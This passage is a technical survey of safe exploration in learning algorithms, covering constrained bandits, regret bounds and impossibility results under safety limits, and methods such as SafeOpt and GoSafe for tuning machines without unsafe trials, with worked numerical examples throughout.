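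Pacchiano and colleagues also simulated four options with average rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and average costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The learner knew that the first option cost nothing. Regret grew as they lowered the limit, but the algorithm stayed within the limit and its reward approached the best possible. At a limit of 0.2, the best plan was to take the fourth option every time, because it had the highest reward and its cost equalled the limit. They averaged only 10 runs per setting, so the simulation illustrates the effect of the margin but doesn't measure it precisely.

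### What every algorithm must lose

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of

max{ √(KT), 1/margin² }

if the run is long enough. The proof compares two problems that differ only in the cost of one option. A version with smaller rewards has a limit of 0.11 and a safe option that costs 0.10 and earns 0.1. A high-earning option costs 0.13 and earns 0.8. A doubtful option earns 0.4 and costs either 0.13 or 0.10.

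If the doubtful option has a risk of 0.13, the learner should never use it, because the high-earning option earns twice as much at the same risk. Each use loses 0.4. If its risk is 0.10, it should replace the safe option, and a learner that ignores it loses 0.2 per round. Distinguishing the two risks takes on the order of 1/0.03², or about 1,100, trials of the doubtful option, which lose about 440 units if its risk is 0.13. With a margin of 0.1 and the same proportions, the two possible risks differ by 0.3, and about 11 trials are enough.

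This leaves a wide range between what the algorithm guarantees and what the proof shows to be unavoidable. For four options, a million rounds and a margin of 0.01, the two figures are 200,000 and 10,000. Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, show that a small margin can indeed multiply the √T term. In their setting, costs vary around fixed averages, but losses, which take the place of rewards, can follow any sequence. They prove that the worst-case regret is at least of the order of

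D · √T / margin

plus a term for ordinary learning. Here D is the typical difference per round between the losses of the known safe strategy and those of the best permitted one. With D = 0.2 and a million rounds, this lower bound is about 2,000 for a margin of 0.1 and 20,000 for a margin of 0.01, leaving out constants. If the safe strategy is almost as good as the best one, D is small and the limit causes little loss.

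Their algorithm blends the strategy that a more permissive learner would choose with the safe strategy until the presumed risk meets the limit. If the safe strategy has a risk of 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, the algorithm gives the safe strategy 8/9 of the first round, which leaves the same 1/9 for exploration as in the earlier example. Its regret depends on D and the margin in the same way as the lower bound, but the proof also contains a fixed term of order K/margin⁶. At a margin of 0.1, this term is a million per option before constants, so the guarantee is of little use except in extremely long runs. Genalti and colleagues do not settle whether the margin must also multiply the ordinary part of the regret, but conjecture that it need not.

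### When every action must be safe

If the limit applies to each action taken, lotteries no longer help, and the learner can test riskier options only after learning about them from safe ones.

Suppose the actions are settings x between 0 and 1, and the average risk of a setting is w · x. The learner knows only that w is at most 1. With a limit of 0.2, every setting up to 0.2 is safe whatever w is. If w is 0.25, all settings up to 0.8 are safe, but the learner has to establish this from trials at low settings. At x = 0.2, an error of 0.05 in the measured risk becomes an error of 0.25 in w. With the confidence radius used above, 10,000 trials at 0.2 lower the upper bound on w to about 0.51, which certifies settings up to 0.39 as safe. Trials at 0.39 then give estimates of w that are about twice as precise. The certified range keeps growing towards 0.8 but never reaches it.

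*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) analyses this kind of problem for actions with several features. The learner observes only a noisy loss, not the risk, but both depend on the same unknown weights in a known way. The algorithm first takes random actions from a small region that is safe under all possible weights. It then chooses the most promising action from the set it has certified as safe, and updates that set after every round.

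The length of the first phase depends on how far the best safe action's risk is from the limit, a distance Amani and colleagues call the safety gap. This differs from the safety margin, which concerns the action known to be safe at the start. If the gap is positive and the learner knows its size, a first phase whose length grows with the logarithm of T and the inverse square of the gap is long enough to certify that the best action is safe. The algorithm then learns as it would without a limit, and its regret is of order √T.

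If the best action lies exactly on the limit, the learner can never certify it and has to settle for an action slightly inside. After T′ exploratory rounds, the resulting loss is of the order of 1/√T′ in each later round, so the total is roughly

T′ + T/√T′

With a million rounds (T), 1,000 exploratory rounds (T′) give a total of about 33,000, 10,000 give 20,000, and 100,000 give 103,000. The best T′ and the regret are both of the order of T^(2/3), which is 10,000 here, compared with 1,000 for √T.

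When the gap is unknown, a learner can plan for the worst case, but it may then explore far longer than necessary. Amani and colleagues also tried estimating the gap during exploration and stopping once the estimate indicated that the learner had explored enough. This reduced regret in simulations with a positive gap, but they proved no separate guarantee for this method.

They left open whether any algorithm could improve on T^(2/3) when the gap is zero. Results for related problems suggest that the answer depends on what the learner observes and which actions it may take. Pacchiano and colleagues describe an algorithm by Moradipari and colleagues with regret of order √T/τ, apart from a factor for the number of features. The algorithm requires a convex set of actions that includes a harmless zero action, so the learner can scale a risky action down instead of choosing at random whether to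 take it in full. If risk is proportional to the size of the action, taking one-ninth of the action carries one-ninth of the risk, and nobody faces the full risk.

Blending also works when the rule sets a minimum reward. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) requires the average reward in each round to stay above a threshold slightly below the average reward of a known baseline. The algorithm blends the baseline with a random action, in proportions that keep the reward above the threshold under all plausible weights. Once it has certified a better action, it blends from that action instead, which allows more exploration. Its regret is of order √T · log T. The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so it never lies on the limit, and the learner knows a minimum size for the gap between the best action's reward and the threshold.

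The dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano also relies on scaling down, but its small trials are unusually informative. In the example with settings, a trial at 0.2 measured w only one-fifth as precisely as a trial at 1 would have. In the dosing model, random variation shrinks in proportion to the dose's effect, so any dose above zero measures the underlying toxicity equally well. Regret is then of order √T for a fixed number of patient features, with a factor that grows like 1/τ when the limit is low. This assumption about random variation would not fit a drug whose side effects appear only at high doses.

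In their simulations, with limits between 0.1 and 1, an algorithm that controlled only the average cost let the actual cost exceed the limit in 13 to 24 percent of rounds. Their own algorithm, which limits the actual cost, exceeded the limit in 0.02 percent.

### Several steps in a row

In many problems an action also changes the situation, or state, that the learner faces next. A safe action can then lead to a state where every action breaks the limit. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, study a learner that repeats an H-step task many times and must stay under the limit at every step.

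The algorithm plans backwards from the last step. It identifies the states it can certify as safe at that step, then the actions one step earlier that can lead only to those states, and so on back to the first step. The algorithm requires a complete safe plan for the first attempt. The learner must also know which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. Without that knowledge, it might avoid a good action forever because of a danger that does not exist, or run into a danger it had overlooked.

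Shi and colleagues prove that regret over N attempts of H steps each is at least on the order of H√N or H/margin², whichever is larger, leaving out the number of features. For ten steps and a margin of 0.01, the second term in their bound is about 4,200. They measure the margin at the riskiest step of the known safe plan, then reduce it to allow for uncertainty about the next state. A single step close to the limit can therefore make the bound large, even if every other step is well below the limit.

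Uncertainty about a late step can also delay learning about an early one. A learner may know the exact risk of its first action and still be unable to take it, because it has not yet certified the states that follow as safe. The algorithm therefore adds a bonus for plans whose later steps are uncertain. Its regret bound, like that of Pacchiano and colleagues, grows with √N and is inversely proportional to the margin.

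### Recommending the best safe option

In some problems, earning rewards during the trials matters less than making a good recommendation at the end. Without a risk limit, a good recommendation can take only a few trials. If one option earns 0.7 and another 0.1, finding the better one takes on the order of 1/0.6², or about three, trials of each.

A limit on risk makes the same choice much harder. Suppose the better option has a risk of 0.4, the other has a risk of 0.1, and the limit is 0.2. The best lottery then chooses the better option one-third of the time and earns 0.3. If the better option's risk is 0.41 instead, the correct share is 32 percent. No finite number of trials can determine the exact share, and even a recommendation within 0.01 of the best reward requires knowing the risk to within about 0.015, which takes on the order of 4,400 trials. Most of the effort goes into finding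 how often the better option may be used, rather than whether it has the higher reward.

In *Safely Optimal*, Das, Azize and Basu show more generally that identifying the exact best safe policy is statistically unstable. They therefore look for a policy that is safe and within a chosen distance ε of the best, and prove lower bounds on the number of trials this takes. Their algorithm estimates rewards and costs, uses the lower bound to choose which options to sample more, and stops when the evidence is sufficient. The number of trials it needs approaches the lower bound as the required confidence increases.

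### Allowing small violations

A learner that may occasionally break the limit can avoid most of these difficulties. Genalti and colleagues also study this soft rule, which restricts only how fast total violations grow. Their algorithm treats a strategy as permitted until the data show that it breaks the limit, so it can try an untested option immediately instead of only once in nine or 90 rounds.

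Genalti and colleagues prove that the regret is then at most of the order of √(KT), a bound that does not depend on the margin. The total violation is also of the order of √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. With four options and a million rounds, √(KT) is 2,000, so ignoring constants and logarithms, the average violation is 0.002 per round.

Violations can be very uneven even when their average is low. With a limit of 0.2 and the confidence radius used above, the learner needs about 44 trials to rule out always taking an option with a risk of 1, and those trials exceed the limit by a total of 35 units. For an option with a risk of 0.3, it needs about 2,760 trials, and the total excess is about 276. The largest violations come early and affect whoever is present in those rounds. A company that slightly exceeds its advertising budget may not mind, but the first 44 patients given a dangerous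 treatment would not benefit from a low average over a million rounds.

Comparing the two kinds of result shows where the factor of 1/margin comes from. Both learners start out knowing equally little about the options' risks. The strict learner has to give up reward while it gathers proof that an option is safe. The permissive learner exposes others to the excess risk while it gathers proof that an option is unsafe.

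### When a safety rule makes learning easier

A safety limit can also reduce how much there is to learn. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, October 2026) shows that forbidding some actions can remove sources of randomness from a task. Suppose a driver can take a main road that always earns 0.4, or a shortcut that earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The shortcut's earnings have a variance of 0.25, so estimating their average to within about 0.1 takes about 25 trips. If the shortcut breaks the safety limit, the driver only needs to learn what the main road earns, which takes one trip.

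Zuo and colleagues make this precise for tasks with several steps. They count the largest number of random branches on any safe path, B, and measure the largest difference in expected future reward between the possible outcomes of a branch, S. The variance that random changes of state add to the total reward is at most

S² · B / 4

For the shortcut, S and B are both 1, and the formula gives exactly 0.25. A rule can therefore help either by removing branches or by leaving only branches whose outcomes are about equally good.

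Their algorithm uses this by exploring less where the observed rewards vary little. It does not need to know a safe plan in advance. It allows violations, but their total grows at most on the order of the square root of the number of attempts. If every safe plan has a fixed total reward, the algorithm's regret in a given problem grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of attempts. In the worst case, regret still grows with the square root.

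But the driver first has to find out that the shortcut is forbidden, which takes many trips if its risk is only slightly above the limit or if it only rarely leads to a place with no safe way out. Zuo and colleagues include a separate term for this difficulty in their regret bound, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid either that term or the one for random rewards. Regret also doesn't include the reward lost by following the rule. The shortcut earns 0.5 on average, so the driver loses 0.1 per trip by avoiding it.

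## When permitted actions reveal nothing about forbidden ones

A learner that must be safe in every round can still explore if it can take a risky action rarely or in small amounts. In some problems it can do neither, because it must take each option in full or not at all, and the safety limit applies to whichever option it takes. Trials of the permitted options may also look the same whether a forbidden option is safe or dangerous. Sridharan and Yoo (2024, revised 2025) work out when these conditions make good performance impossible.

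### Actions that might be safe and actions that certainly are

In the model, an unknown function gives each action a risk score, and an action is safe if its score is zero or less. The learner starts with a list of functions that includes the true one. In each round it takes an action and gets a noisy reading of that action's score. It also sees the loss that every action, including the forbidden ones, would have caused in that round.

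As readings accumulate, the learner drops the functions that fit them badly. The set of actions that might be safe (safe under at least one remaining function) can then only shrink, and the certified safe set (safe under every remaining function) can only grow.

In an invented example, there are three options and three possible functions, and the learner knows from the start that option A is safe.

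| Possible function | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At first the learner can certify only A, because B and C are unsafe under function 3. If function 1 is true, readings of A average −0.4. If each reading has a typical error of 1, ruling out function 3 takes on the order of 1/0.3², or about 11, readings, after which the learner can certify B. But functions 1 and 2 differ only at C, so no number of trials of A and B can show that C is safe.

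### A safe action that provides no information

In the simplest example that Sridharan and Yoo give, the certified set never grows. The risk score is linear, and the only action known to be safe is zero. In one dimension, an action is a setting x between −1 and 1, and its score is w · x, where w is an unknown number between −1 and 1. If w is negative, all positive settings are safe, and if w is positive, all negative ones are. At least half of the settings are therefore safe, but the learner does not know which half. The action zero scores 0 for every w, so its readings contain only noise, and the learner learns nothing about w however many rounds it plays.

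Suppose that a setting of x loses 0.5 − 0.5x per round, so a setting of 0 loses 0.5 and a setting of 1 loses nothing. If w is negative, the learner could safely use 1, but it stays at 0 and loses 0.5 more than necessary in every round. The problem would be easy if the learner could try other settings, because it could soon estimate w well and it already knows which settings lose least.

If the limit on the score is a positive number b instead of zero, all settings between −b and b are safe for every w, and their readings depend on w. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm scales each promising action down until it can certify the result, and its regret is of order √T/b for a fixed number of dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over a million rounds is 10,000 for b = 0.1, 100,000 for b = 0.01, and a million for b = 0.001, which is no better than losing the maximum in every round.

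Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, had earlier reached regret of order T^(2/3) for linear limits with a known safe action. Hutchinson, Liao and Alizadeh, in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, improved this to order √T at about the same time as Sridharan and Yoo.

### When the certified set cannot grow

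The general criterion concerns a set of actions, P, that meets three conditions:

1. Every action in P is safe.
2. For every action outside P, some function on the learner's list gives all actions in P their true scores but makes the outside action unsafe.
3. The best action in P loses at least c more per round than the best safe action.

Sridharan and Yoo show that any learner that must be safe under every function on its list then has regret of at least cT. In the table, if function 1 is true, P consists of A and B. If B loses 0.4 per round and C loses 0.2, then c is 0.2, and the regret over 1,000 rounds is at least 200.

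The argument assumes that the learner may use all of P from the first round and knows the exact score of every action in P, which is more than it could ever find out. For any action outside P, the second condition guarantees a function that makes the action unsafe and agrees with the true function everywhere in P. As long as the learner stays in P, its data are the same under both functions, so it is equally likely to try the outside action under either. Trying the action would break the limit under the function that makes it unsafe, so a safe learner must avoid it under that function, and therefore also under the true function, even if the action is actually safe. The learner therefore stays in P and loses at least c in every round.

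If a safety guarantee only has to hold with 95 percent probability and there is only one doubtful option, the learner can decide at random before the first round whether to try it, doing so in 5 percent of runs. In the example, this lowers the expected regret from 200 to 190 at best, and the regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Weighing loss against information

Sridharan and Yoo also define a quantity, V, that measures the conflict between safety and learning in a single round. An ordinary learning algorithm first picks an action from all those that might be safe. The learner then replaces it with a certified action, or a random choice among certified actions, and calculates

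V = [extra loss from the replacement] − κ · [width of the replacement]

The width of an action is the largest difference between the scores that the remaining functions give it. If the width is zero, all the functions give the action the same score, and trying it can't rule any of them out. The number κ sets how much loss a unit of information is worth. The learner picks the replacement with the lowest V, assuming the least favorable losses.

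Suppose option A in the table loses 0.5 per round. In the first round, the tempting option is C and the only certified one is A. The extra loss is 0.3, and the width of A is also 0.3, since its score could be −0.1 or −0.4. With κ = 1, V is zero, so the information gained offsets the extra loss. After function 3 has dropped out, the best replacement is B, with an extra loss of 0.2 and a width of zero, so V is 0.2 for every κ.

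The learner can't keep taking actions with a large width forever, because the readings from those actions rule out functions and so reduce the width. For linear functions, the widths of the actions taken sum to at most order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If V never rises above zero, the extra loss due to safety is at most κ times this sum.

The impossibility theorem covers the opposite case, where for some κ the average of V stays above zero as the run gets longer. No safe algorithm's regret can then grow more slowly than the number of rounds. In the proof, the learner keeps taking the certified action with the greatest width unless a certified action with a low enough loss appears. Its uncertainty about the certified actions shrinks towards zero, but no such low-loss action ever appears. All the actions it certifies along the way then form a set P that meets the three conditions.

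### What the theorem assumes

The learner observes all the losses, so it can calculate exactly how much using C would reduce its loss. Bandit feedback would give it less information, so the impossibility applies there too. The same reasoning does not extend the algorithm's guarantees to bandit feedback, and Sridharan and Yoo left that problem to future work.

*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) proves regret of order √T for a learner that sees only the reward and cost of the option it takes. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the paper limits only the expected cost of a lottery and assumes a known safe action with a positive safety margin.

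The theorem about V applies only as the number of rounds grows without bound, because the scores of the certified actions become exactly known only then, so it gives no figure for a run of 1,000 rounds. The criterion with three conditions does give one, but someone has to find a suitable set P first. For the theorem, Sridharan and Yoo also keep the losses fixed and assume that every unsafe action loses exactly as much as the best safe one. The learner therefore gains nothing by breaking the limit, and its regret comes only from being unable to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

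The result depends heavily on which functions are on the list. If a chemist could rule out function 2 on theoretical grounds, the learner could certify C as soon as it had ruled out function 3. If the list contained every conceivable function, the learner could never certify anything beyond its initial set. The probability of each function does not affect the result, so function 2 blocks C whether its probability is 90 percent or one in a million.

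Sridharan and Yoo give a condition that the list of functions must meet for safe learning to work when the number of options is finite. As long as any option remains in doubt, the remaining functions must disagree by some minimum amount about at least one certified option. Option A met this condition while function 3 was still on the list. The condition can fail for a machine whose better settings lie beyond a band of unsafe ones.

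### Evidence that runs out

Permitted actions may also provide some information, but too little. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) studies a device that earns more when it runs harder but may overheat if it is worn. In a simple numerical version, a command of size u, between 0 and 1, earns u. It uses up u² units of the device's heat reserve if the device is worn and none if it is healthy. The reserve starts at 1 unit, and the safety rule forbids it from falling below zero. After each command, the controller gets a reading that averages u if the device is worn and zero if it is healthy, with a typical error of 1.

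Until the controller has good evidence that the device is healthy, the squares of its commands may add up to no more than 1. Splitting a large command into many small ones does not help, because the evidence from a command of size u also grows with u². One command of size 1 and a hundred of size 0.1 use the same reserve and provide the same evidence. Saligrama measures evidence by the expected logarithm of how much better the data fit one explanation than the other. By this measure, the controller can collect at most 0.5 before it has to exceed the reserve of a worn device. The command that exceeds the reserve can't be justified by its own reading, which arrives only after the command is sent.

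If the chance of a violation must be at most 1/T², where T is the number of rounds, the controller needs about 2 log T of evidence before it can run the device hard. That is about 14 for 1,000 rounds and 28 for a million, but the available evidence stays at 0.5 however long the run is.

A healthy device could earn 1,000 in 1,000 rounds, but a controller that always allows for wear earns at most about 32. Saligrama's bound implies that if the device is healthy, every safe controller has an expected loss of at least about 294. Over a million rounds, this minimum is about 303,000. It rises to about 492,000 if the device could have any degree of wear, starting from zero, because very slight wear is harder to detect but would still use up the reserve over such a long run.

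Limited evidence can be enough for a partial answer. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of eight places. Saligrama's formula implies that narrowing it down to two places with 95 percent reliability takes at least 1.1 units of information, compared with 1.8 for finding the exact place. Full learning is possible when the controller can repeat informative experiments without using up its safety margin. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, and regret grows at most on the order of √(T log T).

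### Rules that limit only the total violation

The obstacle disappears under a soft constraint, which limits only how fast total violations grow. The learner can then use an ordinary algorithm to choose among the actions that might be safe. Sridharan and Yoo prove that its regret is no higher than that of ordinary learning, and that the bound does not depend on V. An action that might be safe can exceed the limit by at most its width, so the total violation is at most the sum of the widths, which is on the order of √T for linear functions.

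In the example with settings, this learner can try x = 1 immediately. If w is 0.5 and each reading has a typical error of 1, it needs roughly 11 trials to be 95 percent sure that the setting is unsafe, and those trials exceed the limit by a total of about 5. If w is 0.05, it needs about 1,080 trials, with a total excess of 54. The largest total excess over a million rounds is about 1,600, which occurs when w is so small that the learner detects the violation only at the end.

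No algorithm can do well on every problem of this kind without some violation. For tasks with S possible states, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) shows that any algorithm whose regret always grows more slowly than T must have a total violation of at least the order of √(ST).

A simple rule can find unsafe options that cause damage at random. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) first considers a standard under which any chance of damage makes an option unsafe. The learner tries all the options and drops any option the first time it causes damage. It never drops a safe option, and an option that causes damage with probability μ lasts 1/μ trials on average. If three of ten options cause damage at least 10 percent of the time and the rest are safe, a learner that picks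 at random among the remaining options finds all three within about 127 rounds on average, after each has caused damage once.

### What one forbidden trial would be worth

Suppose the baseline loses 0.5 per round and the only other option loses 0.2. The other option is safe with probability 0.1, and a single trial would show whether it is. As in the clinic's case, using the baseline provides no information about the other option.

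If the option is safe, switching to it saves 0.3 in each of 1,000 rounds, or 300 in total. The chance of this is one in ten, so the trial is worth about 30 in expectation. But there is a 90 percent chance that it breaks the limit. If a violation costs D, the trial pays when

0.9 · D < 30

so D must be less than about 33. Losses in the model lie between 0 and 1, so this is equivalent to 33 rounds with the worst possible ordinary loss.

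More generally, if the option is safe with probability q and would save g per round, the break-even cost of a violation is

[q / (1 − q)] · g · T

The table gives this cost for a saving of 0.3 per round.

| Probability that the option is safe | 1,000 rounds | 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 33 | about 33,000 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 300,000 |
| 0.99 | about 30,000 | about 30 million |

An absolute ban forbids the trial in all six cases. Someone who defends the ban by comparing expected losses must believe that a violation causes a loss of more than 30 million units in the last case. The break-even loss grows without limit as the number of rounds increases and as the option becomes more likely to be safe, so no finite loss can justify the ban in every case. A ban limited to cases like the first is much easier to defend, because it requires only that a violation cause a loss of more than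 33 units.

The calculation also depends on how many trials it takes to learn whether the option is safe. If it took ten violations to establish that the option was unsafe, the break-even cost would be about 3.3 per violation.

### Harms that should not have a price

One reply is that some harms should not be traded against gains in this way, because the harms and gains fall on different people. If each round is a patient, the first patient would face a 90 percent chance of receiving an unsafe treatment so that the other 999 might do better. Many people believe that a doctor may not do this without the patient's consent, however large the benefit to others. The probability of 0.1 is also a guess about an option that nobody has tried, and the person guessing may want the trial to go ahead. A ban prevents people from trying the option on the basis of an optimistic guess.

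The calculation also fails if the possible harm has no upper limit. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives the example of two actions, one with unlimited benefits and the other with unlimited harm. A learner with no other information can only guess which is which, so it cannot guarantee low regret.

These are strong reasons for banning some trials, but in one case out of ten, the ban denies the patients 300 units of benefit that they could have had safely.

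The reply is weaker when other people will face the untested option anyway. If 1,000 patients elsewhere will receive it unless a trial shows that it is unsafe, the trial causes an expected 0.9 violations and prevents an expected 900. Each violation counts equally in both figures, so even someone who refuses to assign a value to harm can compare them. The first patient can still object to bearing the risk for others, which is a reason to look for the information elsewhere, such as from laboratory tests or someone who already knows. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only what the learner can find out from its own permitted actions.

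## Tuning a machine from one known safe setting

When an engineer tunes a machine, a trial of one setting usually gives some information about similar settings. A drone that flies steadily with a control setting of 1.00 will probably not crash at 1.01. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm based on this idea. Every setting SafeOpt tries has to be safe, so it starts with at least one setting known to be safe and certifies new ones outward from it, on the assumption that safety changes gradually between settings.

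In the original version, a single score measures both performance and safety, and it must never fall below a threshold. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated the two for robotics, where an aggressive controller can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot dangerously. They used their version to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

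### How one trial certifies its neighbours

Suppose a setting is safe if its safety score is zero or more, and the score can't change by more than 0.2 per unit of distance between settings. If the starting setting has a score of 0.6, the score can't reach zero less than 3 units away, because 0.6/0.2 = 3. The learner can therefore certify every setting up to 3 units away without trying any of them. In general, it certifies a new setting if

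[lowest plausible score of a certified setting] − [maximum slope] × [distance] ≥ 0

Using the lowest plausible score allows for measurement error. If the score of 0.6 is accurate only to within 0.1, the learner has to use 0.5, and the reach falls to 2.5 units.

The reach also shrinks as the learner approaches an unsafe region. Suppose the true score falls by 0.1 per unit and is zero at setting 6. If measurements are exact and the learner always tries the outermost certified setting, it progresses as follows.

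| Setting tried | Score | Reach | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 5.25 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 5.625 |

Each trial halves the remaining distance, so the learner never reaches 6. If it can measure scores only to within 0.05, it stops at 5.5, where the true score is 0.05 and the lowest plausible score is zero.

The learner can't jump over an unsafe band either. A setting on the far side is further away than the unsafe settings in between, so a trial that certified it would certify them too, which can't happen if the limit on the slope is correct. If the machine has two or more controls, the learner may be able to go around the band through other safe settings.

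### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt predicts scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar scores. The model gives an estimated score and a standard deviation for each setting, and SafeOpt uses them to calculate upper and lower bounds on the score. It keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so a certified setting stays certified.

For example, suppose that settings are one unit apart, the maximum slope is 0.2, and the learner has certified settings 0 to 3. It has these bounds on safety and performance:

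| Setting | Safety score | Performance | Could enlarge the safe set? | Could be the best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.50 | No | No |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 0.55 to 0.75 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.50 | Yes | No |

A setting could enlarge the safe set if a safety score equal to its upper bound would certify at least one new setting. At setting 3, the upper bound is 0.70, and a score that high would certify every setting up to 6. A setting could be the best if its upper bound on performance is at least 0.55, the highest lower bound on performance in the table. Setting 0 meets neither condition, so the learner ignores it. Among the others, the learner tries the setting with the widest interval on either measure. This is setting 3, whose safety interval is 0.60 wide. If the trial raises setting 3's lower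 bound on safety to 0.40, the learner can certify settings 4 and 5.

Setting 3 can't be the best of the four, so a learner that chooses settings only for their performance would never try it. Sui and colleagues tested such a learner, which always took the most promising certified setting, on 100 randomly generated functions. It did worse than SafeOpt on average because it sometimes skipped poor settings at the edge of the safe set and so never found the better ones beyond them, which is another form of incomplete learning.

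They also tested the algorithms on recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in injured rats. A stimulation counted as safe if the muscle activity it produced reached a threshold. An algorithm without a safety rule soon chose a stimulation that fell below the threshold. SafeOpt very rarely did so while exploring a large part of the settings it could reach.

### The best setting within reach

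Sui and colleagues define what a safe learner can hope to find by imagining that it knows the score of every starting setting to within a small error ε. It adds all the settings it can certify as safe from these scores, learns the new settings' scores to within ε, and repeats this until it can add no more. The result is the reachable safe set.

Their theorem guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 95 percent, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and the setting it recommends after a finite number of rounds is within ε of the best one in the reachable safe set. The number of rounds in the guarantee grows with the number of reachable settings and at least as fast as 1/ε².

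The guarantee does not cover safe settings outside that set. No algorithm could certify them using the same slope limit and scores known only to within ε, so the restriction isn't specific to SafeOpt. As in Sridharan and Yoo's impossibility theorem, the permitted trials can't rule out that these settings are dangerous. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) likewise guarantees only the best setting within a reachable part of the range.

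A learner can sometimes reach a separate safe region by running more rounds. If two safe regions meet in a narrow passage where the score is 0.03, a learner with an error of 0.05 can't get through, but one with an error of 0.01 may. According to the bound, reducing the error that much takes at least 25 times as many rounds. If an unsafe band separates the regions, more rounds don't help.

*BOATS* (Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this second case. Dharmaputra and colleagues use SafeOpt to control pressure oscillations that can damage gas turbines. They tested it on real laboratory combustors, but their illustration uses an invented formula with one setting between 0 and 16. Settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 are safe, and the learner starts in the first interval. Within 30 rounds it finds the best setting there, at about 7.5, where the quantity it is trying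 to minimise is about 100. It never reaches the second interval, where that quantity is about −155 at a setting of 14. It could have found this setting if it had also known of a safe setting nearby. Dharmaputra and colleagues expect that the problem could arise in real experiments.

Regret is usually measured against the best setting a safe learner can reach, so it can leave out this loss. Sui and colleagues measured it this way in their tests on random functions, and the algorithm without a safety rule had negative regret because it found settings that scored higher than any the safe learners could reach. Those settings were also safe, since the original version defines a setting as safe if its score is high enough.

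### Trying a setting with a backup ready

SafeOpt treats a trial as uninterruptible. But a robot's trial takes time, and a program monitoring it can often intervene before anything breaks. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) relies on such interventions to try settings outside the certified set.

GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state (its initial position and speed). It then tries certified settings from other starting states to learn which setting can keep the robot safe from each of them, and uses these settings as backups. It tries an uncertified setting only when it can learn no more this way. If the robot reaches the edge of the region where a backup is known to work, GoSafe switches to the backup. Switching does not prove that the uncertified setting was unsafe, so GoSafe may try it again once the region has grown.

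Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a machine that balances a pole on a rotating arm. GoSafe spent 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on learning backups. It then tried uncertified settings. Most of these trials ended early, but it eventually found a second safe region, where the best setting was slightly better than the best in the first. The pole never fell. A standard algorithm that tolerates failures found a similar setting within 28 trials in one run, with 10 failures, and within 18 in another, with 7. It was faster partly because the researchers had configured it to explore more quickly. Avoiding failures took many more trials, which is worthwhile for a fragile robot but perhaps not for a sturdy one.

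GoSafe requires a machine whose state the program can monitor and a backup that takes effect in time. It also makes the same smoothness assumptions as SafeOpt. GoSafe is sure to find the best setting only if that setting keeps the machine inside the region for which GoSafe can learn backups. If the best setting takes the machine outside that region, even briefly, GoSafe stops the trial every time. A backup also can't prevent harm that becomes visible only when it is too late to intervene.

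### Keeping a way back

A learner that moves through an environment can get stuck without breaking any safety limit. A rover may be able to drive safely down into a crater whose walls are too steep for it to climb. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore let the learner visit a new place only if it meets three conditions:

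1. The learner has certified the place as safe.
2. It can get there without passing through an uncertified place.
3. It can return from there to the places it had already certified, again by a safe route.

They simulated a Mars rover on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25. Without the third condition, the rover soon got stuck. When it ignored steepness, it attempted an unsafe slope at the edge of a crater. With all three conditions, it explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version that met the conditions but did not look for places that might enlarge the safe set explored only a small part of that area.

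The algorithm must be given the destination of each move, but not whether the move is safe, and it assumes the ground's height changes smoothly. The return condition is stricter than the one in Shi and colleagues' planning method, which only has to avoid dead ends until the task restarts. The condition's drawback is that the rover will never enter a safe valley it can't leave, even if the valley contains what the rover is looking for.

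### If the smoothness assumption is false

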